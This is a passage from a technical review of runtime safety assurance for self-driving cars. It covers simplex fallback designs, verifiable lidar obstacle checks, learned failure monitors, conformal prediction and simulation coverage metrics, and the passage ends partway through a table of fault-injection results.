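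Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allowed for different parameters on wet roads, ice and snow. Koopman and colleagues extend this with the "micro-ODD", a small part of the operational design domain that the car selects to match its current surroundings. For example, a micro-ODD for dry asphalt would have a range of friction narrow enough to give a usable following distance. They prefer this to feeding probability distributions through the RSS equations. The uncertainty is then the chance that the car has selected a micro-ODD that does not contain the actual conditions.

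This reply works well for rain and snow, which a car can usually recognise before it needs to brake, but less well for a patch of black ice. A regulator can set how hard a car may assume the car ahead will brake, but that does not change how hard the other driver brakes. Somebody still has to estimate from road data how often the chosen values are wrong.

### Does a safe fallback always exist?

The fallback premise requires a place where the car can safely remain, and designers usually assume that a stopped car is safe. Pek's method does restrict where the car may stop, and in the left-turn scene it never lets the car stop inside the intersection. Two events in San Francisco show how the assumption can fail. Neither involved a published simplex design, but any simplex vehicle would face the same problem.

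On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. According to Cruise's recall report to the US road-safety regulator, the car's software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and commanded the car to pull over. An investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired, found that the car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching more than 7 mph.

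Pulling over is a sensible fallback after a minor side impact because it clears the lane, but here it was dangerous, and the car should have stayed where it was. The right choice depended on the pedestrian's location, which the car had got wrong. A designer could have proved that the pull-over manoeuvre avoided all surrounding traffic, but the proof would not have protected the pedestrian because its model did not include a person under the car. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a collision.

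In the second event, on 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and a number of Waymo's driverless cars stalled in the streets. Unlike the first event, this one involved no error about the surroundings. Waymo explained in its published account that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

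Waiting for help is a cautious choice for a single car at a junction, but many cars waiting at once block streets that other traffic and emergency services need. A proof about one vehicle does not cover this, because its set of unsafe states includes collisions but not blocked roads. It also assumes that someone will be free to answer each request for help.

### Simplex designs in simulated traffic

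*Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2021) presents Simplex-Drive, an early simplex system for driving. The learned controller is trained by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. The fallback uses velocity obstacles, which rule out every velocity that would lead to a collision. A verified module switches between the two. Chen and colleagues prove the design correct and report that, in simulated lane changes in dense traffic, Simplex-Drive always kept the car safe without sacrificing performance.

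The standard velocity-obstacle method assumes that other vehicles keep their current speed and direction, which is a stronger assumption than that they drive lawfully. In dense traffic, drivers change both all the time. Frequent recalculation helps, but a proof would still need to assume a limit on how much speed and direction can change between two checks.

Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) tested a similar design on city streets. They trained a planner on human driving and added a rule-based fallback layer to check its decisions. Their work shows that such a layer can run on a real vehicle, which Simplex-Drive's simulations could not show.

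A car can also avoid every collision and still fail to do its job. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave each simulated car a mission to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas, and reach the goal within a fuel budget. They then injected faults into the high-level commands, so the car might skip a checkpoint or take a route it could not finish. Their monitor simulates each command several steps ahead and rejects it if the car would come too close to another vehicle or the road edge, or if the mission would become impossible. A fallback then slows the car and keeps it in its lane.

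Over 108 runs per method, the mission succeeded 44 per cent of the time with no protection and 73 per cent with the new monitor. With a simplex monitor adapted from Simplex-Drive, the success rate was also 44 per cent. That monitor detected none of the mission faults because it was not designed to detect them. In a smaller trial with a learned controller, success rose from 28 to 75 per cent.

The failures are more informative about the fallback premise. In all 30 runs that failed under the new monitor, the fallback took over but could not rescue the mission. In 24 of them, the car also failed on ordinary driving safety, often in dense traffic. Better detection would have helped in some cases, because the monitor detected the fault late or not at all in nine runs. In the rest, the car mainly needed a more capable fallback, which is harder to verify.

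### Missed danger and needless intervention

A monitor can err by letting a dangerous command through or by overriding a safe one. Pek points out that a method that overestimates where other road users might go makes only the second error as long as its assumptions hold. The designer can reduce needless interventions by allowing for fewer possible behaviors, but the monitor will then miss more dangers when road users behave in ways the designer excluded.

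Pek and Althoff measured needless interventions in afternoon commuter traffic on a 17-kilometre route near Munich. A human drove, and the researchers checked the recorded driving afterwards, so the monitor never took control. In the drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks, or 1.64 per cent, would have triggered an escape manoeuvre. They went through all 101 by hand:

| Verdict | Cause | Checks |
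|---|---|---|
| Justified | Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 |
| Justified | Too much uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 |
| Justified | Pedestrian suddenly entered the lane | 3 |
| Needless | Model lacked right-of-way rules | 33 |
| Needless | Solver failed to find an existing escape | 14 |
| Needless | Vehicle ahead left the mapped area | 7 |

More than half of the interventions were needless, although the longest would have lasted only 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30 per cent. Better software could remove the solver failures without reducing safety. In the 33 cases with missing right-of-way rules, the monitor predicted that oncoming cars would turn across the car's path. Adding the rules would remove these false alarms, but the monitor would then no longer guard against a driver who ignores the rules.

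Better prediction can reduce both errors, so the trade is not always this direct. When Tsai and Hariri's monitor predicted only one step ahead, it triggered the fallback about 17 times per run, and 52 per cent of missions succeeded. When it predicted four steps ahead, it triggered the fallback about 5 times per run, and 72 per cent succeeded.

A needless intervention can also be dangerous. In *Causal Scene Narration*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on LMDrive, a vision-language-action model that steers from camera images, lidar and written instructions. They drove 16 routes in the CARLA simulator and repeated each setting five times. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each infraction. A simple monitor that braked hard whenever a collision was less than two seconds away cut the average score from 32.49 to 22.02. The car kept stopping and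 restarting until it got stuck, and it also incurred larger penalties for infractions.

Li and colleagues also built a simplex monitor that checks for semantic errors instead of short distances. It hands control to CARLA's rule-based driver if the model is told to turn but plans to go straight, or if the car applies throttle but does not move. Neither condition occurred in 96 logged route runs. Yet with this monitor added to richer written descriptions of the scene, the score was 35.74, compared with 40.45 for the same descriptions alone.

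Li and colleagues think the cause lies outside the switching logic. The software around the monitor limited steering to 80 per cent and throttle to 90 per cent at all times, which they think cut short the sharper evasive manoeuvres that the richer descriptions encouraged. The explanation is plausible, but they did not rerun the test without the limits, and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap slightly. If they are right, the monitor made the driving worse without ever intervening, and counting its interventions would not have revealed the problem.

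## Can a monitor catch what learned perception misses?

Every proof so far relies on the state premise, that the sensors report the car's true situation. A monitor can compute stopping distances perfectly and still let the car hit an obstacle that is missing from its data. If the monitor gets its list of obstacles from the same neural network as the learned controller, it misses every obstacle the network misses and can approve a command that leads to a crash.

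In *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) reviewed four fatal crashes that followed this pattern and had public investigation reports. In three of them, the driving system did not detect a truck, a semi-trailer or a crash attenuator (a roadside energy absorber) in its path. In the fourth, the software kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and eventually ignored the person. Four crashes are a small sample, and Bansal and colleagues caution that these lapses did not necessarily cause each crash.

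A designer can give the monitor its own sensor path that is simple enough to verify. The alternative is to keep the network's output and continuously estimate whether the network is reliable on its current input.

### A lidar check that engineers can verify

Bansal and colleagues narrow the task to finding which parts of the road are blocked and how far away the blockage is. A car can avoid a collision without being able to tell a van from a skip. Underestimating the distance to an obstacle makes the ride somewhat less comfortable, but overestimating it can cause a crash, so only overestimates need a strict limit.

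For this reduced task they use Depth Clustering, an existing lidar algorithm with no neural network. A lidar stacks its lasers vertically, and the algorithm works up each column of returns from the lowest beam, which it assumes has hit the ground. It computes the slope from each point to the next. On a flat road the slope stays near zero. When the slope changes by more than a threshold (10 degrees in their tests), the algorithm marks that point and every point above it as part of an obstacle.

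An engineer can work out exactly when this rule has to succeed. If two beams hit an upright obstacle on flat ground, the line between the two points is vertical, so the algorithm always detects it. One beam is enough if the slope up from the last ground point is steep enough. But the beams spread with distance. Neighbouring beams a third of a degree apart are about 29 cm apart at 50 metres and 44 cm apart at 75 metres, so a low obstacle can fall between them. The guarantee therefore takes the form

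y ≥ kx + b,

where y is the obstacle's height, x is its distance, and k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. The algorithm always detects an obstacle that satisfies the inequality, provided that three conditions hold:

- Each beam returns from the first solid thing it hits.
- The obstacle is wide enough to catch a beam, which means just under 18 cm at 75 metres for the lidar on Waymo's cars.
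- At least one beam hits the ground in front of the obstacle. The main Waymo lidar first reaches the ground 6.7 metres away, so closer obstacles need other sensors.

The condition about returns is the one most likely to fail on the road. Fog, rain, dust and smoke scatter the beams, and very reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces may not return them. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the rule of thumb that the lidar's range falls tenfold in haze and a hundredfold in dense fog.

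### The speed limit that follows

A car that can only guarantee detection out to a certain distance must be able to stop within it. Take D as that distance less a safety margin, a as the braking deceleration and L as the delay before braking. Setting the stopping distance from the earlier formula equal to D gives a top speed of

v_max = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

Bansal and colleagues calculated this limit as 17.71 m/s (64 km/h) for a simulated car with a = 7.5 m/s² and L = 0.01 s, approaching an obstacle 0.75 metres high, about the height of a sedan's rear. That speed implies a D of about 21 metres, although the lidar's nominal range was 100 metres. Its 32 beams were too widely spaced to guarantee detecting something that low any further away.

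The 10-millisecond delay is optimistic because the paper's own safety software took up to about 48 milliseconds in the worst case, and real brakes add more delay. With the half-second delay from the earlier stopped-car example, the limit drops to 14.4 m/s (52 km/h).

Haze would cut the simulated lidar's range to 10 metres and the original speed limit to about 44 km/h. In dense fog the range would be 1 metre, which is less than the 3.9 metres to the first ground return, so the guarantee would not hold at any speed. The car therefore has to measure visibility as it drives. Bansal and colleagues leave that to existing methods, but if the chosen method is a neural network, the safety argument again depends on a learned component.

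The theorem also covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so it does not guarantee safety when a car pulls out or an oncoming driver crosses the center line.

### How Perception Simplex uses the check

Perception Simplex runs the lidar check alongside a full set of learned driving software. In each cycle:

1. The neural network lists the objects it has detected, and the lidar algorithm lists its obstacles.
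2. The safety software looks for lidar obstacles that no network detection covers.
3. For each of these, it computes whether the obstacle and the car could meet within the time the car needs to stop.
4. If they could, it applies the brakes.

The design responds only to missed obstacles. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps into the road. While the network misses the deer, the safety software brakes. Once the network detects the deer, the safety software releases the brakes, even if the car then hits the animal, because the software cannot determine whether swerving would be worse. Catching a planner that drives into a detected obstacle requires a different monitor, such as one that checks braking distance.

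To test the lidar algorithm on real data, the researchers picked 16 clear-weather scenes at random from Waymo's public dataset. Of 98,224 labelled obstacles, 7,565 posed a collision risk and were far enough away for the main lidar. An automatic comparison matched 7,402 of these to the algorithm's detections, and the researchers inspected the other 163 by hand as possible misses. In 153 cases, they found that the human-drawn label was larger than the vehicle or offset from it. In the other 10, the algorithm had split one vehicle into two boxes. They concluded that the algorithm had missed none of the 7,565 obstacles.

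The 7,565 obstacles are far from independent, because the same car appears in many consecutive frames. If they were independent, zero misses would put the true miss rate below about 1 in 2,500 with 95 per cent confidence, so the real upper limit is higher. The scenes also contain no fog or heavy rain, in which the proof's assumptions fail.

Bansal and colleagues then simulated 2,400 approaches to a stopped vehicle, at speeds from 5 to 40 m/s and starting distances from 10 to 100 metres. Below the 17.71 m/s limit, Perception Simplex with missed detections injected had the same outcomes as a car that braked fully from the start. Above the limit, it crashed more often than that car. The researchers acknowledge that the proof covers the separation of obstacles from ground, but not the later steps that filter out noise and draw a boundary around each obstacle.

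### Letting the safety layer use learned outputs

Perception Simplex brakes too readily because it has no information about lanes and can treat a car parked beside the road as a threat. A neural network could supply the lane boundaries, but safety standards prohibit a safety layer from relying on unverified learned outputs. *Synergistic Simplex* sets out conditions for relaxing that rule.

The paper models the driving software as a graph, with an arrow from one function to another wherever a fault in the first can cause a fault in the second. The safety layer may use a learned function's output if no path of arrows in either direction connects that function to the network's obstacle detector. Lane detection meets this condition, so if the obstacle detector alone fails, the lane boundaries are still correct and the lidar check works as before.

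The paper excludes functions upstream of the obstacle detector, such as a step that prepares the sensor data, because a fault there could make the network miss the obstacle and disable the lidar check at the same time. It also excludes functions downstream of the detector, because feeding their output back would create a loop that the proof does not handle.

What if lane detection fails? The paper argues that a car with wrong lane boundaries may drift into oncoming traffic anyway, so designers have to assume correct lanes just as they assume working brakes. The new link does add risk when lane and obstacle detection fail together. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane fault leads to unsafe driving, f₂ the same chance for a missed obstacle, and f₃ the chance that a lane fault corrupts the safety layer. When both functions have failed, the chance of unsafe driving is

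- f₁ with Perception Simplex,
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with Synergistic Simplex, and
- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ with no protection.

If f₁, f₂ and f₃ were 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, these would come to 20, 36 and 60 per cent.

The paper's definition of independence is weaker than the word suggests, because it forbids a path between the two functions but allows them to share a source. In the paper's main tests, one end-to-end network, TransFuser++, produces both the lanes and the obstacles from the same camera and lidar data, so glare or a fault in a shared layer could corrupt both. A shared layer would be upstream of the obstacle detector and would also reach the safety layer through the lane output, and the paper's theorem rules out this kind of path. Finding out how often the two functions fail together requires road data, because the graph doesn't include that information.

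For the tests, the researchers recorded the network's commands on an empty road in the CARLA simulator, then replayed them with an obstacle present, as if the network had missed it. When the obstacle was near the lane but not in it, Synergistic Simplex could release the throttle instead of braking hard. They ran each setting ten times:

| Design | Runs with a collision, obstacle in lane | Routes completed, obstacle near lane |
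|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Neither protected design completed the route with an obstacle in the lane, because each run ended once the car had stopped. The architecture also includes a link through which the safety layer reports the obstacle to the planner and requests a new plan. The safety layer then brakes only if the new plan fails its check. TransFuser++ cannot accept such reports, so the researchers tested this link separately in nuPlan, another simulator, where the car completed the route in 29 of 39 runs.

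The gap between one completed route and seven is unlikely to be due to chance, but ten runs provide little evidence of safety. Ten runs without a collision are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true collision rate as high as 26 per cent. The safety claim therefore has to rest on the proof, which assumes static obstacles, working sensors and correct lane detection. The CARLA tests met all of these assumptions, in daylight and clear weather with no other traffic. They show that the design brakes less often when its assumptions hold, but they did not measure how often the assumptions hold on a road.

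### Can a monitor tell when the network is out of its depth?

A lidar check for solid obstacles cannot detect a traffic light's color or determine whether a pedestrian is about to cross. There may be no verified alternative to the network for such tasks, so researchers have tried to predict the network's errors instead.

One method is out-of-distribution detection, which measures how far the current input differs from the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes it as only one part of monitoring, alongside checks on the sensors, the flow of data, and the network's speed and outputs. It can work fairly well at detecting unusual inputs. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 83 per cent for telling images of bad weather and other adverse driving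 conditions from normal ones. AUROC is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen adverse image as more unusual than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

A monitor that flags unusual images may not catch a missed pedestrian, because detectors also miss people in ordinary scenes, for instance when someone is small or half hidden, and often cope well with strange ones. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested whether three standard out-of-distribution methods could pick out everyday photographs containing a person the detector had missed. The methods scored between 52 and 54 per cent, barely better than guessing.

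The network's own confidence is no better a guide, because when it misses an object altogether, there may be no detection to assign a confidence to. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) found that low confidence predicted missed objects worse than chance, with a score of 44 per cent. They suggest this is because the detector misses more objects in crowded scenes, which are also more likely to contain at least one object that it detects with high confidence. Another approach is to train several networks and treat disagreement between them as uncertainty. *Synergistic Simplex* notes that such estimates can flag doubtful outputs but provide no guarantees.

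Monitors do better when researchers train them on examples of the detector's actual failures. Yatbaz and colleagues built one for a lidar detector. It reads statistics from the detector's internal layers over four frames and predicts whether the detector has missed any road user in a corridor 11 metres wide and 50 metres long ahead of the car. In their test data, from real drives, 918 of 6,019 frames contained such a miss. The designer can set the monitor to catch more of them, at a price:

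| Frames with a miss that the monitor caught | Good frames that it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |
| 99% | over 90% |

At the 90 per cent setting, the monitor would flag about 826 frames with a miss and 3,275 without one, so four alarms in five would be false. At the data's two frames per second, that is more than one false alarm per second of driving without a miss. A car that braked at each one could not make normal progress. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as a lightweight supervisory signal and say it is not a safety mechanism on its own.

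*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports much better figures. Its monitor caught 29 of 31 silent failures and raised no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios. With samples this small, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 79 to 99 per cent. The paper puts the upper limit on false alarms at 3.6 per cent, which would still mean one in 28 normal scenarios. In both missed failures, the network had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. After such an error, the car might still avoid a pedestrian in its lane, but it would not predict that a pedestrian on the pavement could step into the road.

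A monitor can also compare predictions with what happens next. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) describes a monitor that tracks the error in a network's forecasts of other road users' paths and raises an alarm when the pattern of errors changes. The error only appears once the other road user has moved, so every alarm is delayed. Setting the monitor to raise fewer false alarms makes the delay longer.

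### A guarantee with a condition attached

None of these monitors has a guaranteed miss rate. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that work with any detector, offers one. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) applies a version called conformal risk control to a camera-based detector.

The detector gives every possible object a score, and the car ignores objects that score below a threshold τ. Lowering τ reduces misses but adds false alarms. To choose τ, an engineer collects n calibration images in which people have labelled every object, and computes R(τ), the average fraction of real objects per image that the detector misses at that threshold. The engineer then picks the highest τ that satisfies

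n/(n+1) × R(τ) + 1/(n+1) ≤ α,

where α is the largest acceptable miss rate. The last term on the left allows for the worst case, in which the detector misses everything in the next image. With 199 calibration images and α = 20 per cent, for example, the average miss rate in calibration can be at most 19.6 per cent. The theorem then guarantees that the expected miss rate on a new image is no more than α.

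The guarantee requires the new image and the calibration images to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Images drawn at random from the same pool meet this requirement, but images from a car entering a fog bank do not, because the next thousand will all be foggy even if fog was rare in the pool.

Taylor and colleagues measured the effect with a limit of 20 per cent on missed objects. A threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28 to 36 per cent of objects at night. Calibrating separately for night brought the misses back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. The car would also need to identify the current condition to pick the right threshold, and the researchers' attempts to recognise fog from camera images failed.

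The limit was too loose for safe driving, since it let the detector miss one object in five. A much stricter limit was not achievable, because the detector could not find 11 to 18 per cent of the objects at any allowed threshold. The guarantee is also an average over images, so a detector could meet it while finding everything on most roads and almost nothing on a few.

Broken exchangeability can also lead to fewer misses. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) uses a conformal method to predict regions that should contain a vehicle's future path 90 per cent of the time. After calibration on slow traffic, the regions contained 99.8 per cent of the paths of fast traffic. The paper takes this as evidence that the method is robust, but attributes the result to fast vehicles following straighter, more predictable paths. If the method had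 been calibrated on fast traffic and tested on slow traffic, the regions would presumably have contained fewer than 90 per cent of the paths.

Taylor and colleagues say theory can bound the damage, but the bound depends on how far road conditions differ from the calibration data, which is unknown in practice. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) likewise lists changes in weather, lighting and sensors as threats to its guarantee, and points to a test on a second driving dataset where the effect already appears.

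### A learned monitor needs tests of its own

Like the earlier proofs, the lidar check holds no matter how the network changes. A monitor trained on the network's failures depends on that network, so its miss rate is valid only for the detector and conditions used to measure it.

The share of errors that a monitor catches varies widely. Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, trained the same kind of monitor for two camera-based detectors on two driving datasets. On one dataset, it failed to flag 20 or 21 per cent of the frames with a missed object, depending on the detector. On the other, it failed to flag 3 or 13 per cent. The monitor probably reached 3 per cent by flagging most frames, because its AUROC in that setting was its lowest, at 72 per cent. Keser and Knoll do not report a false-alarm rate that would confirm or rule this out.

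Monitors also perform worse in the conditions where a car most needs them. Zimmermann and colleagues trained theirs to reject images in which the detector had probably missed a person, and set it to reject 5 per cent of good images. On familiar photographs, the detector found 84.5 per cent of the people in the images that the monitor accepted, up from 64.3 per cent with no monitor. On images of rain, snow and fog, the figure rose only from 66.1 to 71.4 per cent. The monitor therefore cut the share of people missed by more than half in familiar conditions, but by less than a sixth in bad weather. The paper's conclusion gives 85 per cent for both familiar and new kinds of image, which its results contradict.

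Monitors also need new tests after the detector is retrained. Monitors like those of Yatbaz and colleagues and of Keser and Knoll take input from the detector's internal layers, and Taylor and colleagues note that fine-tuning their detector would invalidate every calibration.

Those tests require many detector failures. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a monitor catches at least 99 per cent of the detector's misses, a tester must collect 299 independent misses, and the monitor must catch all of them. The tester needs another 299 for each condition in which the monitor's catch rate might differ, such as night, fog or a new city. Collecting these misses takes more driving as the detector improves.

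## What do simulation coverage metrics measure?

Dangerous situations are too rare on the road for developers to wait for them, so most tests of a learned controller run in a simulator. Developers must choose which scenarios to run and when to stop. Software engineers use coverage metrics for both decisions, and *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles* (Tahir and Alexander, 2020) reviews how researchers have applied these metrics to self-driving cars.

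*Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a review led by the Dutch research organisation TNO, sorts the metrics by whether they yield a percentage and whether tests can realistically reach 100 per cent. Simulated miles yield no percentage because they have no upper limit. Neither does the number of failures found, because nobody knows the total. These are the main metrics that do:

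| Metric | What the tester counts | What 100 per cent means |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement coverage | Written requirements with a test | Every requirement has at least one test |
| Code coverage | Lines or branches of code that ran | Every line or branch ran at least once |
| Neuron coverage | Units of a neural network that became active | Every unit became active in at least one test |
| ODD coverage | Tags such as "rain" or "roundabout" | Every tag appears in at least one test |
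| Parameter-space coverage | Bins of parameter values, alone or combined | Every chosen bin or combination has a test |
| Situation coverage | Starting situations | At least one test began in every listed situation |
| Database coverage | Moments or road users in recorded driving | The stored scenarios account for all of them |

Nothing in the last column depends on how well the car drove. With most of these metrics, a test that ends in a crash raises the score as much as one that ends safely.

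### Code, requirements and neurons

Code coverage suits conventional software because a bug is usually in particular lines, and tests cannot reveal a bug in a line that never ran. A neural network runs the same few lines of arithmetic for every image, so one photograph of an empty road can bring its code to 100 per cent coverage without testing whether it detects pedestrians. Requirement coverage has a similar weakness. One test with a stopped car covers the requirement to stop for stationary vehicles, but the network may still miss a stopped car at a different angle.

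Researchers proposed neuron coverage to fill this gap. Each unit, or neuron, in a network outputs a number, and the tester counts it as active if the number exceeds a threshold. Researchers hoped that inactive neurons would point to untested behaviour, as unexecuted lines do in ordinary code.

Experiments in 2019 and 2020 undermined that hope. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) tested networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs, and compared coverage with robustness, which is how well a network withstands small changes to its input. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with one robustness score, between −0.16 and −0.29, and no significant correlation with another. Most of the coverage metrics did correlate with one another, so they seem to measure something in common other than robustness. *Is Neuron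 Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) summarises other critiques from the period, including one which found that the coverage of a set of natural images did not correlate with how many of them the network got wrong.

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) found slightly more support for neuron coverage than earlier work had. It repeated a comparison between two ways of generating difficult inputs. One looks for inputs that activate new neurons, and the other uses the network's gradients to find the small changes that most increase its error. The gradient method again found more defects, but retraining with it did not repair the defects that the coverage method had found. Neuron coverage may therefore help testers find some failures they would otherwise miss, even though a high score is poor evidence that few failures remain.

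### Ten parameters, ten bins each

Parameter-space coverage looks outward, at the traffic situation. Suppose a logical scenario has ten parameters, such as the car's speed, the distance to an obstacle and the height of the sun, and the tester divides each range into ten bins. If each simulation takes one second on one machine, the effort needed for "100 per cent" depends on what the tester decides to count:

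| Every one of these has a test | Tests needed | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Bin of each parameter | 10 | 10 seconds |
| Pair of bins from two parameters | At least 100 | Under 2 minutes |
| Triple of bins from three parameters | At least 1,000 | About 17 minutes |
| Cell, with all ten parameters fixed | 10,000,000,000 | About 317 years |

Covering all pairs takes at least 100 tests because any two parameters have 10 × 10 combinations of bins, and each test covers only one of them. The total stays this low because the same test also covers one combination for each of the other 44 pairs of parameters. A standard mathematical construction covers every pair in 121 tests.

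Those 121 tests reach about one cell in 80 million. For any three parameters, they cover at most 121 of the 1,000 combinations of values. If the car fails only when the road is wet, the sun is low and a cyclist comes from the left, a test set with perfect pairwise coverage will probably miss the failure. Testing pairs makes sense if most failures depend on one or two parameters, but the coverage score is no evidence that they do.

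*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) requires a test set to include a minimum number of tests in each chosen cell and tests at the edges of the bins. The set must also cover every combination of two or three influential parameters and each listed malfunction. An algorithm then looks for the smallest set that meets all these requirements. This is more demanding than counting bins one parameter at a time, but an engineer still has to choose the cells and decide which parameters are influential.

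### Changing the score without changing the car

The earlier example of a car approaching a stopped vehicle used four speed bands and five distance bands, and one test in each of the 20 boxes gave 100 per cent coverage. If the tester halves the width of every band, there are 80 boxes, and the same 20 tests cover only 25 per cent of them. If all the boxes were merged into one, a single test would give 100 per cent coverage.

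Tests can also miss crashes within a wide bin. Suppose the car starts braking after half a second and slows at 6 m/s², as in the earlier stopping-distance example. For the bin covering speeds of 20 to 25 m/s and distances of 60 to 80 metres, the obvious test is the midpoint, 22.5 m/s and 70 metres. The car passes because it needs about 53 metres to stop. But if the stopped vehicle comes into view at 60 metres, the car crashes at any speed above 24 m/s. Crashes make up about 2 per cent of this bin, which the tester has marked as covered and passed. Halving the bin's width in both dimensions does not help, because the midpoint of the new bin with the highest speeds and shortest distances, 23.75 m/s and 65 metres, is also safe.

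An engineer could find this corner with the braking formula, but a learned controller has no such formula, and its failures can also occur outside corners.

Weissensteiner and Stettinger (2024), in *Explainable Safety Argumentation for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles*, propose reporting the coarseness of the bins alongside the coverage. In their example, a manufacturer claims total coverage only because it tested coarsely, so on coverage alone it looks better than a competitor that tested much more finely but has slightly lower coverage.

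Their coverage score weights each bin by how often real traffic falls into it. If half of all approaches to a stopped vehicle happen at 20 to 25 m/s, a test for this band contributes half of the speed coverage. The second number is the variance of parameter values within each bin, which indicates how far real cases may lie from the value tested. For evenly spread values, halving a bin's width cuts the variance to a quarter.

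Weissensteiner and Stettinger then combine the two numbers in an illustrative acceptance rule,

required coverage = 1 − 1/(250r + 10),

where r measures the variance left by the bins. For r = 0.02, the required coverage is 93.3 per cent. Coarser bins demand more coverage, and even the finest bins demand 90 per cent. The paper calls r "residual risk", but it is not a chance of harm, and converting it into one would take further assumptions about how the car behaves between tests.

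Data about real traffic can reduce the number of tests this kind of testing needs. Weissensteiner and Stettinger used recorded trajectories at one intersection to place their tests where traffic was concentrated. They needed 83 per cent fewer tests in one logical scenario and 76 per cent fewer in another than if they had assumed that all values were equally likely. The basic method treats parameters as independent, but in the first scenario a vehicle's heading depended strongly on its position in the lane, so they handled those two parameters jointly. A tester who overlooked such a dependence would give some combinations the wrong weight.

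Variance measures distance between parameter values, and a small distance is reassuring only if the car behaves similarly at nearby values. The braking formula meets this condition, but for a neural network it is an assumption that needs separate evidence.

### Comparing a scenario database with recorded driving

All these metrics start from a list that somebody wrote, and the list may omit things that happen in traffic. Comparing it with recorded driving can reveal some of these omissions. De Gelder and colleagues describe one metric for the share of recorded moments that the stored scenarios cover, and another for the share of relevant road users they cover. If a recording shows a motorcyclist riding between two lanes of traffic and no stored scenario includes this, both scores can fall below 100 per cent.

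A perfect score would not show that the recordings contain everything relevant in the ODD. To estimate what is missing, some researchers measure how much of the parameter space the recorded scenarios occupy, fit a curve to how that amount grows as data accumulate, and calculate where the curve will level off. By construction, this kind of score reaches 100 per cent only with infinite data.

Labelling the recordings is also expensive. In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) automated the work for 90,000 short scenes from a fleet of autonomous vehicles. They used 68 types of traffic conflict, such as a vehicle turning across another's path, from a large American study of everyday driving. They trained a vision-language model on 8,000 labelled scenes and used it to label 80,000 more. Then they trained SCOUT, a much smaller network, to reproduce those labels from data the car's perception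 software already computed.

SCOUT took 7.3 seconds per scene, compared with 69.4 for the larger model and 10 to 15 minutes for a person. At that speed, one graphics processor could label all 90,000 scenes in about eight days, while people would need at least 15,000 hours. On average across the groups of conflicts, SCOUT found 79 per cent of those present, and 82 per cent of the conflicts it reported were real. (The "true" labels came from a largely automated annotator too.)

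These errors matter most for rare conflicts, because a single false label is enough to mark a type of conflict as covered when it never occurred in the recordings. SCOUT also depends on the car's own perception software, so a motorcyclist the software missed might also be missing from the coverage count. Yildiz and colleagues warn that SCOUT can inherit biases from the machine-made labels. Its output is most useful for finding types of conflict that a dataset lacks, and it does not show how well the car handled the conflicts in the dataset.

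### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Tahir and Alexander (2021), in *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested this directly in the CARLA simulator. They define a situation as the starting configuration of a test. Each of theirs had two cars on crossing paths at a T-junction, with one of 12 combinations of routes and one of six levels for each of eight environmental conditions, such as fog and road friction. That makes about 20 million possible situations. They ran 100 at a time, chosen by a program that favoured the routes and levels it had used least. For comparison, they also chose 100 at random.

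The car under test detected the other one with a single camera and a neural network, and braked if it came too close. It was not a good driver, crashing in 30 of 100 runs with either method. Tahir and Alexander then deliberately introduced three faults, one at a time, and counted the additional crashes:

| Introduced fault | Extra crashes, random choice | Extra crashes, situation coverage |
|---|---|---|
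| Car ignores detections below 95 per cent confidence | 39 | 28 |
| Car ignores vehicles away from the centre of the image | 24 | 21 |
| Car brakes only when the other is extremely close | 10 | 7 |

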